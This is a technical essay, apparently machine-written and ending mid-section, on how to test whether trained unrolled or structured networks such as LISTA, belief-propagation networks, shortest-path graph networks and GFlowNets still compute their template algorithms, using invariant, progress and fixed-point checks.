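# Verifying that a trained structured network still implements its template algorithm

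## Networks built on the plan of an algorithm, and what training can change

Most neural networks have a general-purpose layout of stacked layers that do simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets the parameters by reducing a measured error, the loss. A smaller family of networks takes its layout from a known algorithm that repeats one step until it reaches a solution. The designer writes out a fixed number of those steps, each as one layer, and lets training set some of the quantities inside each step. Engineers call this technique unrolling, or unfolding, and use it in medical imaging, image sharpening, speech separation and wireless communication. The known algorithm is the *template algorithm*, and a network whose layers and connections follow its steps is a *structured network*. The *reference algorithm*, against which the trained network is compared,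 is the template algorithm run untrained with its textbook parameters.

Much of the appeal of these networks is that they promise to be understandable. *Algorithm Unrolling* (Monga, Li and Eldar, 2019) describes the trained network as a "parameter optimized algorithm", which would let an engineer understand it much as one understands the original method. That description is exact at the textbook parameter values, but it is a hypothesis after training, because training can change what the layers compute while leaving the network's diagram the same. Whether the hypothesis holds matters to a radiologist who relies on a reconstructed scan. It also matters for AI safety, since a large learned part may perform computation that isn't in the original algorithm.

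### ISTA and its learned version

The standard example comes from sparse coding. Take a signal $x$, say the $n$ pixel values of an image patch, and a dictionary $D$, a matrix whose $m$ columns are basic patterns. The task is to build $x$ out of few patterns. The Lasso turns this into an optimization problem over the vector $z$ of pattern weights:

$$\min_z \; F_x(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

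The first term measures how badly the chosen patterns reproduce the signal. The second adds up the absolute values of the weights, which drives many of them to exactly zero. The number $\lambda > 0$ sets the balance between the two terms.

ISTA, the iterative soft-thresholding algorithm, solves the Lasso by starting from $z^{(0)} = 0$ and repeating one update. In the notation of Ablin, Moreau and colleagues (2019), in *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding*, it reads:

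$$z^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{ST}\!\left(z^{(t)} - \tfrac{1}{L} D^\top (D z^{(t)} - x),\; \tfrac{\lambda}{L}\right), \qquad \mathrm{ST}(v,u) = \mathrm{sign}(v)\,\max(|v| - u,\, 0)$$

Here $L$ is the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$. The inner expression takes a step of size $1/L$ down the slope of the reconstruction error. The soft-threshold function ST then moves every weight towards zero by $u$, and sets any weight that would cross zero to 0. With $u = 0.2$, a weight of 0.9 becomes 0.7 and a weight of −0.1 becomes 0.

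Multiplied out, the update is a linear function of $x$ and $z^{(t)}$ followed by a simple nonlinearity, which is also the form of a network layer. Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun noticed this in 2010 and built LISTA, "learned ISTA", with layers

$$z^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{ST}\!\left(W_x^{(t)} x + W_z^{(t)} z^{(t)},\; \lambda \beta^{(t)}\right)$$

in which training sets the two matrices and the threshold. If every layer has

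$$W_x = \tfrac{1}{L} D^\top, \qquad W_z = I - \tfrac{1}{L} D^\top D, \qquad \beta = \tfrac{1}{L},$$

then $T$ layers of LISTA output exactly what $T$ steps of ISTA output. Designers often start training from these values. In Gregor and LeCun's original network all layers shared one set of parameters ("tied" weights), while most later versions give each layer its own.

The gain in speed is large. *Learning to optimize*, a tutorial by Chen, Liu and Yin (2024), cites the original measurements on image patches. FISTA, a version of ISTA sped up by momentum, took 18 iterations to reach the error of a single LISTA layer when the dictionary had 100 patterns, and 35 when it had 400.

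### Two more templates

Belief propagation is a method for reasoning about many uncertain variables at once. It works on a factor graph, which writes a joint probability distribution as a product of local terms, $p(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_a f_a(\mathbf{x}_a)$. Each factor $f_a$ involves only a few of the variables, and the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Variables and factors exchange messages, which are tables with one number for each value the variable can take. Kuck, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *Belief Propagation Neural Networks*, write the updates as

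$$m_{i\to a}(x_i) = \prod_{c \in N(i)\setminus a} m_{c\to i}(x_i), \qquad m_{a\to i}(x_i) = \sum_{x_k :\, k \in N(a),\, k \ne i} \Big( \prod_{k \in N(a),\, k \ne i} m_{k\to a}(x_k) \Big)\, f_a(\mathbf{x}_a)$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of $i$. A variable multiplies what it has received from all its other factors and passes the product on. A factor combines the incoming messages with its own table and sums out every variable except the recipient. The belief at a variable is the product of all its incoming messages, $b_i(x_i) = \frac{1}{z_i}\prod_{a \in N(i)} m_{a\to i}(x_i)$, with $z_i$ chosen so that the belief sums to one. Implementations also rescale the messages at each round to keep the numbers in range, and they often damp them, which means moving each message only part of the way to its new value.

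If the graph is a tree, belief propagation converges and its results are exact. On graphs with loops, it is an approximation and may never converge. *Fixed Points of Belief Propagation* (2016) notes that a self-consistent set of messages always exists when all factors are positive, but the updates can still cycle or behave chaotically.

The third template, the Bellman-Ford algorithm, finds shortest distances from a source node in a graph whose edges have lengths. The source starts at distance 0 and every other node at some number larger than all the edge lengths together. Each round then applies

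$$d_v^{(k)} = \min\{\, d_u^{(k-1)} + w_{(u,v)} : u \in N(v)\,\}$$

where $N(v)$ includes $v$ itself, at length zero, so that a node can keep the distance it has. After $k$ rounds, $d_v^{(k)}$ is the shortest distance that uses at most $k$ edges.

A message-passing graph network has nearly the same shape: every node holds a vector and updates it from its neighbours' vectors and the connecting edges. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, match the two by making each node take a minimum over its neighbours:

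$$h_v^{(\ell)} = f^{\mathrm{up}}\!\left( \min_{u \in N(v)} f^{\mathrm{agg}}\big(h_u^{(\ell-1)} \oplus w_{(u,v)}\big) \;\oplus\; h_v^{(\ell-1)} \right)$$

Here $\oplus$ concatenates vectors, and $f^{\mathrm{agg}}$ and $f^{\mathrm{up}}$ are small neural networks. If $f^{\mathrm{agg}}$ adds its two inputs and $f^{\mathrm{up}}$ returns the minimum unchanged, the layer performs one round of Bellman-Ford.

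### Learned slots, from one number to a whole network

A *learned slot* is a place in the template that trained parameters fill. Slots vary widely in size, and Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues sort them into four grades in *Deep Unfolding* (2025). The table lists the grades with examples.

| What training sets | Example | Values that give back the template |
|---|---|---|
| Settings of the solver | One step size per layer of ISTA | $1/L$ in every layer |
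| Parameters of the problem being solved | LISTA's matrices and thresholds | The three values given above |
| A correction added to each step | A learned rule in place of damping in belief propagation | Multiplication by the damping constant |
| A neural network in place of the step's formula | DeepSIC, a detector for radio symbols | Often no exact match |

Networks built on ISTA vary widely in how much training can change. For patches of $n = 100$ pixels and a dictionary of $m = 400$ patterns, a network that learns only step sizes has one trained parameter per layer. Ablin and colleagues also treat a version of LISTA that ties the two matrices together, $W_z = I - \alpha W^\top D$ with $W_x = \alpha W^\top$, which has $nm + 2$, or 40,002, parameters per layer. With both matrices free, the count is 200,001.

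Corrections are harder to rank, because how much a correction can change depends on the bounds the designer puts on it. Shlezinger and colleagues write such a layer as $\mathcal{T}(s) + \Delta(s, x)$, where $\mathcal{T}$ is the template's own step and $\Delta$ is a trained network, and they present the correction as a small adjustment to the classical iteration. In their example, which assigns transmission power to interfering radio links, the layer computes the classical weight $w$ and then outputs $aw + b$, where two graph networks supply $a$ and $b$. The correction may well usually be small, but the formula does not require it. If $a$ is near zero, $b$ is almost the whole update, and the classical computation still visibly runs but has almost no effect on the output.

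When the slots are largest, the network keeps only the algorithm's flow of information. DeepSIC follows a method that estimates each of several overlapping radio symbols by subtracting the estimated interference of the others. It keeps the method's rounds and exchange of estimates but replaces the subtraction formula with a compact neural network. In *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization*, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026) use neural networks to produce every update of an optimization method, and only constraints imposed during training tie these networks to the method. The graph network for shortest paths also has neural networks in its slots, but its minimum operation is fixed, and some setting of its parameters implements Bellman-Ford exactly.

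The fixed parts matter as well as the size of the slot, because a designer can change them too. ALISTA, a variant of LISTA, trains only two numbers per layer, but its update replaces the dictionary $D$ with another matrix computed in advance, and no choice of the two numbers turns that matrix back into $D$.

### Four senses of "still implements"

Someone who asserts that a trained network still implements its template could mean any of four things.

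- *Same answers.* The network's output equals the reference algorithm's output. One has to add which output: ISTA stopped after ten steps and ISTA run to convergence give different vectors.
- *Same fixed points.* A fixed point is a state that one more step leaves unchanged. In this sense the network's layer and the template's step leave the same states unchanged, for each input.
- *Same steps.* From any given state, the layer produces the state that the template's step would produce. The trajectories, the sequences of intermediate states from input to output, then agree as well.
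- *Same parameters.* The trained values equal the textbook values.

Veličković and Blundell (2021) draw part of this distinction in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, separating networks that reproduce an algorithm's output from those that, in the strongest case, replicate its intermediate steps.

If a trained network has the same parameters as its template, it also takes the same steps, provided that its layout contains nothing besides the template. If it takes the same steps from every state, it also matches the template in the other two senses, provided that both start from the same point and run for the same number of steps. The converses of these implications do not hold.

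An algorithm's steps do not uniquely determine the parameters of a network that implements it. In the simplest shortest-path network that Nerem and colleagues study, a layer multiplies the distance and the edge length by trained weights, takes the minimum, and multiplies that by another weight. Doubling the first two weights and halving the third leaves the result unchanged, so infinitely many settings carry out the same Bellman-Ford round. A mismatch in raw parameters is therefore weak evidence that the computation has changed.

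An algorithm's fixed points do not determine the steps it takes to reach them. ISTA with any positive step size $\alpha$, and a matching threshold $\alpha\lambda$, has the Lasso solutions as its fixed points. A nonzero weight stays unchanged exactly when the pull of the reconstruction error on it balances $\lambda$, and $\alpha$ cancels from that condition. Suppose the dictionary is the single number 1, with $\lambda = 0.2$ and $x = 0.9$. Starting from 0, a step size of 1 reaches the solution, 0.7, in one step. A step size of ½ passes through 0.35, 0.525 and 0.6125, halving the remaining distance each time. Both converge to the same solution, but their outputs after two layers are 0.7 and 0.525.

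A trained network that shares its template's fixed points can still converge to different answers, because the template may have several fixed points or fail to reach any. Kuck and colleagues tested a trained layer, designed to keep belief propagation's fixed points, on 50 grids of interacting binary variables. The trained layer settled on all 50, while plain belief propagation had not settled on 6 of them after 200 rounds. On the other 44, the typical error in the logarithm of $Z$ was 0.97 for the trained layer and 7.20 for plain belief propagation. On 10 of those 44 grids, the trained layer found clearly better fixed points, so comparing its answers with the template's would show a discrepancy even though the trained layer's answers were an improvement.

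The weakest inference is that a network follows the algorithm's steps because it gives the algorithm's answers. In a LISTA network whose layers have separate parameters, one can permute the rows of the first layer's matrix, which reorders the weights that layer puts out, and then permute the columns of the second layer's $W_z$ to match. The final output stays the same for every input, but the first intermediate state now assigns its weights to the wrong patterns. Tied weights rule out this particular change, because the same permutation would also reorder the final output.

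When a network's layers match the algorithm's steps only approximately, the errors can accumulate. ISTA's step never moves two states further apart, so if each of $T$ layers is within $\varepsilon$ of the true step, the final output is within $T\varepsilon$ of ISTA's. Belief propagation has no such general bound, and where it behaves chaotically, a small error in one round can grow in the next.

All four senses also need a stated set of inputs. If the network and the algorithm have equal parameters, they agree on every input of every size. Equal answers on a test set show agreement only on that set. Veličković and Blundell illustrate this with sorting. A good sorting algorithm is guaranteed to work on lists of any length, whereas a network that has sorted many lists correctly is not guaranteed to sort even the remaining lists of the same length. The set of inputs can also shrink unintentionally.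 ISTA takes the dictionary as an input and works for any dictionary, but LISTA absorbs one dictionary into its trained matrices, and Chen and colleagues warn that it may fail when the dictionary varies.

### Which departures a check should allow

A LISTA network is trained to get further in ten layers than ISTA gets in ten steps, so training would be wasted if the network still matched ISTA step for step. Chen and colleagues give two reasons why training can help. First, the problems that arise in one application resemble one another, so training can find a shortcut that works for them but not in general. The network then loses the template's worst-case guarantee. Second, the mathematical problem that the template solves only approximates the real one. For example, methods that remove noise from photographs by penalizing variation between neighbouring pixels leave unwanted staircase patterns,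 even when they solve their equations perfectly.

The two reasons require different checks. If the goal is to solve the Lasso quickly, the Lasso solutions ought to remain fixed points, and Ablin and colleagues proved that LISTA layers which converge to those solutions must become ISTA steps up to a step size. If the goal is to recover the true signal from noisy data, the Lasso solution is slightly wrong, because the penalty shrinks every weight, as it shrank 0.9 to 0.7 above. A network that recovers the signal well will then move the fixed points, so a test that checks for the Lasso solutions would wrongly fail it.

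So we can't determine whether a trained network still implements ISTA until someone specifies what training may change. A usable specification might let step sizes vary from layer to layer, hold the dictionary fixed, require the Lasso solutions to stay fixed points to within some tolerance, and name the family of signals for which these conditions should hold. Published work often leaves this specification implicit. For instance, Monga and colleagues recommend "a slight departure" from the original algorithm for better performance, but don't define how large a departure counts as slight.

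### What a loss on the final output leaves free

The usual training loss for LISTA compares the last layer's output with the known solution $z^*_i$ for each of $N$ examples:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\| z^{(T)}(x_i) - z^*_i \big\|^2$$

Ablin and colleagues instead minimize the Lasso objective $F_x$ at the output, so they don't need known solutions. Both losses depend on the earlier states $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(T-1)}$ only through their effect on the last one, so any sequence of states that ends at the correct state has the same loss.

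The one-number dictionary, whose textbook values are $W_x = 1$, $W_z = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, is an extreme case. If the second layer of a two-layer network has these values, it outputs the exact Lasso solution for every $x$, and $W_z = 0$ discards the first layer's output. The loss would then be zero whatever the first layer produced, so training could not reduce it by changing that layer. Real dictionaries rarely allow the first layer's output to be discarded completely, but a later layer can still compensate for an earlier one because the loss measures the two together.

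Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro (2023), in *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks*, add that the problem grows with each parameter left free to train, because it widens the space of networks that training searches and makes a convergent one harder to find. They have also observed the result in unrolled networks whose intermediate states wander before the last layer or two jump close to the solution. Shlezinger and colleagues accept a milder form of this behavior as part of the method. They write that when each layer has its own learned objective, the final output can be good even though the intermediate objectives differ from the original, and that the remaining interpretability is structural, not global.

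Designers can limit some of this freedom by adding loss terms for intermediate states or by constraining each layer to make progress. In special cases, supervising only the final output is enough. Nerem and colleagues proved that if the shortest-path network is trained on a particular small set of graphs, with a penalty on the number of nonzero parameters, and its loss is close enough to the minimum, then it must carry out the Bellman-Ford computation, up to a small error, on graphs of any size.

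## Testing properties the algorithm keeps at every step

An invariant is a property that every correct run of an algorithm keeps, such as probabilities that sum to one. A tester runs the trained network on a set of inputs and checks whether its states violate the invariant by more than rounding error. This doesn't require running the reference algorithm, which helps when that algorithm is slow or fails to converge.

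If every correct run has a property and the network's run lacks it, the network is not running the algorithm on that input. Passing the test doesn't prove that the network is running the algorithm, because other computations can have the same property. A pass is stronger evidence when more wrong computations would fail the test, but for the most familiar invariant, almost none would.

### Normalization

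The beliefs in belief propagation are probabilities, so each one must sum to one over the values of its variable. Many networks end in a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers $u$ into

$$\mathrm{softmax}(u)_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

The entries of a softmax output are positive, and they sum to one for any $u$ because the denominator is the sum of the numerators. A network with a softmax output therefore passes the normalization test before training, after training, and with its parameters scrambled. Dividing by $z_i$, as belief propagation does, has the same effect. The test can catch a programming error, but it doesn't show what the layers have learned.

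A two-variable example shows how little a pass means. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ each take the value 0 or 1. One factor, $f_1 = (1, 2)$, favours $X_1 = 1$. A second factor, $f_{12}$, favours equal values. Multiplying them gives a weight for each combination (rows for $X_1$, columns for $X_2$):

$$f_{12} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f_1 f_{12} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 2 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

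The weights add up to 12. The row sums are 4 and 8, so the exact marginal probabilities of $X_1$ are (1/3, 2/3). The column sums are 5 and 7, which gives (5/12, 7/12) for $X_2$. A network that outputs (1/2, 1/2) for both variables gets both marginals wrong, even though each output is normalized.

### Stronger tests for belief propagation

Belief propagation also yields a belief for each factor, a table of joint probabilities for the variables that the factor involves. Kuck and colleagues write it as

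$$b_a(\mathbf{x}_a) = \frac{f_a(\mathbf{x}_a)}{z_a} \prod_{i \in N(a)} m_{i\to a}(x_i)$$

Once the messages stop changing, summing this table over every variable except $X_i$ must give the belief at $X_i$. The sum leaves $m_{i\to a}(x_i)$ times the formula for $m_{a\to i}(x_i)$, which is the product of all the messages arriving at $X_i$. In the example, the pairwise factor's belief is the table of weights divided by 12, and its row and column sums are the two marginals. Before convergence, the factor belief combines messages from two successive rounds, so a mismatch is normal.

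The value of the consistency test depends on where the factor beliefs come from. Suppose a broken network leaves all its messages at (1, 1), so both variable beliefs are (1/2, 1/2). If the tester computes the factor beliefs from the formula, the belief at $f_1$ is (1/3, 2/3), which contradicts the belief at $X_1$, and the network fails the test. But if trained outputs also supply the factor beliefs, they can assign 1/4 to each of the four combinations and 1/2 to each single value. All the sums then match, and the network passes even though every belief is wrong.

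Exactness on trees is harder to satisfy by accident, because the tester compares the network's beliefs with the true marginals. A tester can generate small random trees and compute their marginals by summing over all the combinations. The two-variable graph is a tree, so the answer (1/2, 1/2) fails immediately. The tester can also check how quickly the network settles, since Kuck and colleagues prove that their trained layer does so within $\ell$ rounds on a tree of height $\ell$. However, the test leaves out graphs with loops, which are the reason for training a network.

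Correct answers on trees depend on a rule against double counting. When a variable sends a message to a factor, it leaves out what that factor has just sent to it. In the example, $f_{12}$ sends $X_2$ the message (5, 7). $X_2$ has no other factor, so it should send back (1, 1). If it sends back (5, 7), the next message to $X_1$ is (22, 26) instead of (4, 4), and the belief that $X_1 = 1$ rises from 0.667 to 0.703 because the evidence in $f_1$ is counted twice. Kuck and colleagues note that standard graph networks resend messages in this way.

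In belief propagation, a variable's reply to a factor should not depend on the message that factor just sent. To test this directly, one can change the factor's message and check that the variable's next reply to it stays the same. Checking only the final beliefs is not enough on graphs with loops, because evidence can return around a loop even when belief propagation runs correctly.

Renumbering the variables doesn't change the distribution, so it should renumber the beliefs and change nothing else. Ordinary graph networks have this property by design. In a factor graph, each factor also stores its table with its variables in some order, and changing that order describes the same distribution if the table is rearranged to match. Belief propagation gives the same results either way, but Kuck and colleagues point out that standard graph networks might not. The pairwise table in the example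 can't reveal this fault because it equals its own transpose, but a table with rows (3, 1) and (2, 4) could. Similar tests exist for Bellman-Ford, since some changes to its input don't affect its execution. Passing tests of this kind isn't enough to show that a network implements its algorithm, because a network that always outputs (1/2, 1/2) passes them all.

Before running any of these tests, it helps to know which properties the layout already enforces. Kuck and colleagues' trained layer is exact on trees for any parameters that meet one condition on the learned part, so a tree test on that layer mostly checks the code. They also built a ten-layer version in which a trained final stage estimates $Z$ from the beliefs of all ten layers. This version loses the guarantee on trees but keeps the symmetries, because the final stage averages over every ordering of a factor's variables. A tree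 test on this version therefore gives information about training, but a relabelling test still doesn't. In their experiments, the ten-layer version generalized better than an ordinary graph network to larger grids and to grids from a different distribution. That suggests the invariants are useful, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

### Balance conditions for learned samplers

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are not unrolled solvers, but they have an invariant strong enough to prove their answers correct if it holds everywhere. A GFlowNet builds an object such as a molecule one piece at a time. The aim is to produce each finished object $x$ with probability proportional to a given reward $R(x)$. Partial and finished objects are the states of a graph without cycles, which starts from the empty object $s_0$. A learned forward policy $P_F(s' \mid s)$ gives the probability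 of moving from $s$ to $s'$. The network also keeps a flow $F(s)$, the amount of probability mass passing through $s$, and a backward policy $P_B(s \mid s')$, the share of the mass at $s'$ that came from $s$. The detailed balance condition is

$$F(s)\,P_F(s' \mid s) = F(s')\,P_B(s \mid s') \quad \text{for every transition } s \to s', \qquad F(x) = R(x) \text{ for finished } x$$

*GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) proves that the three functions describe a consistent flow if and only if the first equation holds on every transition. The main step is to sum both sides over all states $s$ that lead to $s'$. The backward probabilities sum to one, so the mass arriving at $s'$ equals $F(s')$. The policy therefore reaches each state with probability $F(s)/F(s_0)$, and each finished object with probability $R(x)/F(s_0)$. The probabilities of the finished objects sum to one, so $F(s_0)$ is the total reward.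 Zero violation therefore proves that the sampler has exactly the right distribution. It doesn't determine the route to each object, because the designer can choose the backward policy freely, and different choices give different flows with the same final distribution.

The proof requires both the condition on finished objects and the equation on transitions. Suppose two finished objects with rewards 1 and 3 are each one step from $s_0$. If training leaves each with flow 2, a policy that picks each with probability 1/2 satisfies the transition equation with $F(s_0) = 4$, but the correct probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4.

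da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, studied this failure in two GFlowNet variants that add intermediate reward signals. They proved that, without the constraint on finished objects, zero loss on every transition leads to sampling in proportion to $R(x)$ times whatever flow training happened to leave at $x$. They suspect that some published experiments had omitted the constraint. They also found that a common accuracy measure missed the problem. It divides the average reward of the samples by the average that a correct sampler would obtain, and caps the result at 100%. Both faulty variants scored 100% when generating sets and multisets. A sampler with an accurate distribution scored 93.7% and 81.4%.

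The proof also requires balance at every transition, and a real state graph has far too many transitions to check. Testers therefore tend to check the states that the sampler visits, which can miss the largest errors. Take two finished objects $A$ and $B$, each with reward 1, and a policy that picks $B$ once in a million runs, with $F(s_0) = 1$. The transition to $A$ is almost perfectly balanced. On the transition to $B$, the usual loss, which is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, is about 191. But a thousand runs have only about one chance in a thousand of reaching $B$. Even the exact average loss over the policy's own runs is only about 0.0002, although the sampler almost never produces $B$, which it should produce half the time.

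A similar failure appears in *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees* by Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), who trained samplers on a four-dimensional grid with 32 cells on each side and high rewards near the corners. One of their training methods was trajectory balance, which Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Trajectory balance* to compare the two directions over a whole path at once. Its total error on this grid was 1.875 out of a maximum of 2, the same error a sampler would get if it filled one of the 16 corner regions correctly and never visited the other 15. Yet its loss spiked less than on a smaller grid where its error was 1.420. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the sampler rarely visiting different reward regions.

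Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, express the role of coverage in a formula. Let $\mu$ be the distribution from which the tester draws states, transitions or paths, and let $\nu$ be concentrated where forward and backward sampling disagree about how often they occur. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) \;\le\; c\,\sqrt{2\,\max_o \tfrac{\nu(o)}{\mu(o)}\;\mathcal{L}}$$

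Here $p$ is the sampler's distribution over finished objects, $\pi$ is the target, and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. $\mathcal{L}$ is half the average squared violation under $\mu$, and $c$ measures the total disagreement. In the example with $A$ and $B$, the transition to $B$ has probability one half under $\nu$ but one in a million under $\mu$, so the ratio is 500,000, which is large enough to offset the tiny loss. If the tester never draws from a place where the two directions disagree, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

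A bound on every violation avoids the coverage problem. Lei and colleagues prove that if the trajectory-balance loss is at most $c^2$ on every complete path, with $c$ now a tolerance, the total variation distance from the target is at most $1 - e^{-2c}$. This distance is half the total error and runs from 0 to 1. If the same limit instead applies to each transition, the bound weakens to $1 - e^{-2Lc}$ for paths of up to $L$ steps. With $c = 0.05$, the path-level bound is 0.095, while the transition-level bound for 20 steps is 0.86, which rules out very little. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) notes that balance on sections of a path, even when exact, is not in general sufficient to establish a flow.

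Lei and colleagues also give a version that works from a sample. The tester draws $m$ paths by starting from finished objects that follow the target distribution and working backwards, and another $n$ paths from the sampler itself. If all of them have a loss of at most $c^2$, then with confidence $1 - 2\alpha$ the distance is at most

$$e^{2c} - 1 + \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{m} + \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{n}$$

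With $c = 0.05$, a thousand paths of each kind and 95% confidence, this comes to about 0.11. The paths from the target are essential, and in the example a sample of ten would almost certainly include $B$. But they are hard to obtain, because drawing from the target is the task the GFlowNet was built to do. For an RNA design task with about 268 million possible sequences, Lei and colleagues used a stored set of the 10,000 best sequences, so the certificate covers only the relative probabilities within that set.

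Da Silva and colleagues propose a test that doesn't check the flows, but draws small random subsets of finished objects and compares the sampler's probabilities within each subset with the rewards. The average discrepancy is zero only if the whole distribution is correct, provided that every subset of the chosen size could be selected. On tasks small enough to compute the true error, its rank correlation with the average discrepancy was 0.99 for sets and 0.90 for sequences, and the test ran up to a thousand times faster. In practice they take the subsets from batches of sampled paths, so the test can still miss errors in regions that the sampling policy almost never reaches.

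A violation of exact balance proves that the flow is not exactly right, but the size of the violation does not reliably show how much harm it does. Lei and colleagues describe a sampler that is correct on a large tree until the reward at one leaf rises from nearly zero to 1. The distribution is then wrong by about 1/N, where N is the number of leaves, while the loss at that leaf can be arbitrarily large. Da Silva and colleagues show that a modest imbalance near the root can do more damage than one near the leaves, because more mass passes through the part of the tree near the root.

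A failure also doesn't show that training is at fault. In one of da Silva and colleagues' experiments, the sampler had to choose between two graphs with rewards 0.1 and 0.9. A standard graph network can't distinguish the two edges that lead to them, so no parameter values could have satisfied the balance condition, and the sampler chose each graph half the time throughout training.

### Progress at every layer

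For optimization algorithms, the natural invariant is that each step makes progress toward a solution. With step size $1/L$, ISTA never raises the Lasso objective, and gradient descent with a small enough step lowers its objective until the gradient is zero. FISTA lacks this property because its momentum can temporarily raise the objective. For algorithms that have it, the tester records the objective, or the distance to a known solution, after each layer.

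Hadou and colleagues studied an unrolled version of gradient descent for a least-squares problem, with a small neural network supplying each step. Its states wandered until a late jump to the solution. When the researchers added noise to the state at the third step, ordinary gradient descent recovered, because its later steps lower the objective from any starting point. The unrolled network ended farther from the solution than it had begun. Its later layers had apparently learned to reach the solution only from the states that the earlier layers usually produced. Hadou and colleagues accept that such noise is unlikely in practice, but take the result as evidence that the network fails to emulate the algorithm it was designed to copy.

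Their remedy is to impose progress during training through one of two constraints on every layer $l$. Writing $y_l$ for the state after that layer, $f$ for the objective and $y^*$ for the solution, the constraints are

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla f(y_l; x)\| - (1-\epsilon)\,\|\nabla f(y_{l-1}; x)\|\big] \le 0$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|y_l - y^*\| - (1-\epsilon)\,\|y_{l-1} - y^*\|\big] \le 0$$

The gradient constraint requires the slope of the objective to shrink by a fraction $\epsilon$ at each layer, on average. The distance constraint requires the distance to the solution to shrink in the same way, so it needs known solutions. Training also adds noise between layers, so that each layer is trained on states outside the usual path.

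For sparse coding, Hadou and colleagues trained a ten-layer LISTA network on small grey images of 1,024 pixels, with 1,228 patterns in the dictionary and $\epsilon = 0.05$. They computed the target solutions by running ISTA for 10,000 iterations. Ordinary LISTA and LISTA with the distance constraint both reached essentially zero distance from the solution at the last layer, so testing only the final answers would not distinguish them. In ordinary LISTA, the distance barely changed across the middle layers, and the sum of the absolute weights stayed almost the same from layer 1 to layer 9. The constrained network approached the solution gradually. When they applied the constraint only from the second layer onwards, the unconstrained first layer moved away from the solution and raised the objective.

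The difference also affected accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. As the researchers added more noise to the images, ordinary LISTA's error grew much faster than the constrained network's. Training ordinary LISTA with noise between its layers didn't close the gap, which supports their view that the constraint was responsible.

Their second experiment shows that the outcome can depend on which quantity the tester records. The task was to fill in a missing 24 × 24 square at the centre of a 64 × 64 photograph of a face. Each of five layers adjusts the image to better match the known pixels, converts it into a code with an invertible neural network, shrinks the code towards zero to make the image more probable, and converts it back. The distance to the true image fell similarly with and without constraints, and the completed faces looked almost identical, so a tester who tracked only the images would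 have passed both networks. But the size of the code fell steadily only in the constrained network, while in the unconstrained one it fluctuated from layer to layer.

Both constraints hold only on average, which makes them weaker than the invariant they replace. Suppose two inputs start at distance 1 from their solutions, and a layer moves one to 0.5 and the other to 1.3. The average is 0.9, so the layer satisfies the constraint with $\epsilon = 0.05$ even though it has made one answer worse. Training on a finite sample weakens the constraints further. Each holds up to a small margin with probability $1 - \delta$, and Hadou and colleagues calculate the probability that all $L$ hold together as $(1-\delta)^L$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and ten layers, that is 35%. They still prove convergence, but only in the limit of many layers and only to a region around a solution. The size of that region grows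 with the margin divided by $\epsilon$.

A stricter test examines each input separately. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LAMA-Net*, complain that unrolled networks "only superficially mimic" the optimization methods they copy. In their own network for reconstructing CT scans, a learned step must lower the objective $\Phi$ by at least a set multiple of the squared length of the move:

$$\Phi(\text{new}) - \Phi(\text{old}) \le -\eta\,\|\text{new} - \text{old}\|^2$$

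At each step, the network checks this condition and another on the gradient for the current scan, so good progress on other scans can't compensate for a bad step on this one.

A layer can make progress on every input without taking the template's step. Hadou and colleagues leave the direction free on purpose, because a better direction than the gradient can reduce the number of layers needed. In the one-number Lasso problem with its solution at 0.7, ISTA with step size ½ moves from 0 to 0.35. A layer that moves to 0.1 and one that moves to 0.69 both reduce the distance to the solution by more than 5%, so both pass.

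## Testing whether the network stops where the algorithm stops

A layer that takes its own route may still stop at the template's solution. Write $T$ for one step of the template and $T_\theta$ for the trained layer. The fixed-point test runs in two directions:

- Start the trained layer at a solution $z^*$ of the algorithm and measure how far it moves, $\|T_\theta(z^*) - z^*\|$. A large move means that training has lost this fixed point.
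- Run the trained layer until it settles at some state $\hat z$, and measure how far the algorithm's own step would move that state, $\|T(\hat z) - \hat z\|$. This distance is the algorithm's residual. A large residual means that the layer stops somewhere the algorithm would not.

The test should check both that the network stops at every solution of the algorithm and that it stops nowhere else. A layer that returns its input unchanged stops at every solution, but also at every other point. If the algorithm has several solutions, a layer that always outputs the same one has no false stops, but it moves away from the other solutions.

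In the one-number Lasso problem, ISTA with step size ½ replaces $z$ with $\mathrm{ST}(0.45 + 0.5z,\ 0.1)$ and stops at 0.7. If training lowers the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05, the trained layer moves 0.7 to 0.75. Applied repeatedly, it settles at 0.8, and one ISTA step would move that back to 0.75. Each of these single steps changes the value by 0.05, although the two fixed points are 0.1 apart. The shift may even help if the goal is to recover a true weight of 0.9.

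### A learned slot in belief propagation

For belief propagation, Kuck and colleagues designed a layer whose fixed points can be settled by proof. They store messages as logarithms. Let $\tilde n$ be the message that belief propagation would send next from a factor to a variable, and $n_{\text{old}}$ the message from the previous round. Ordinary damping sends $\tilde n + \alpha(n_{\text{old}} - \tilde n)$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The trained layer replaces the multiplication by $\alpha$ with a learned function $H$, which takes the differences for all these messages together:

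$$n_{\text{new}} = \tilde n + H(d), \qquad d = n_{\text{old}} - \tilde n$$

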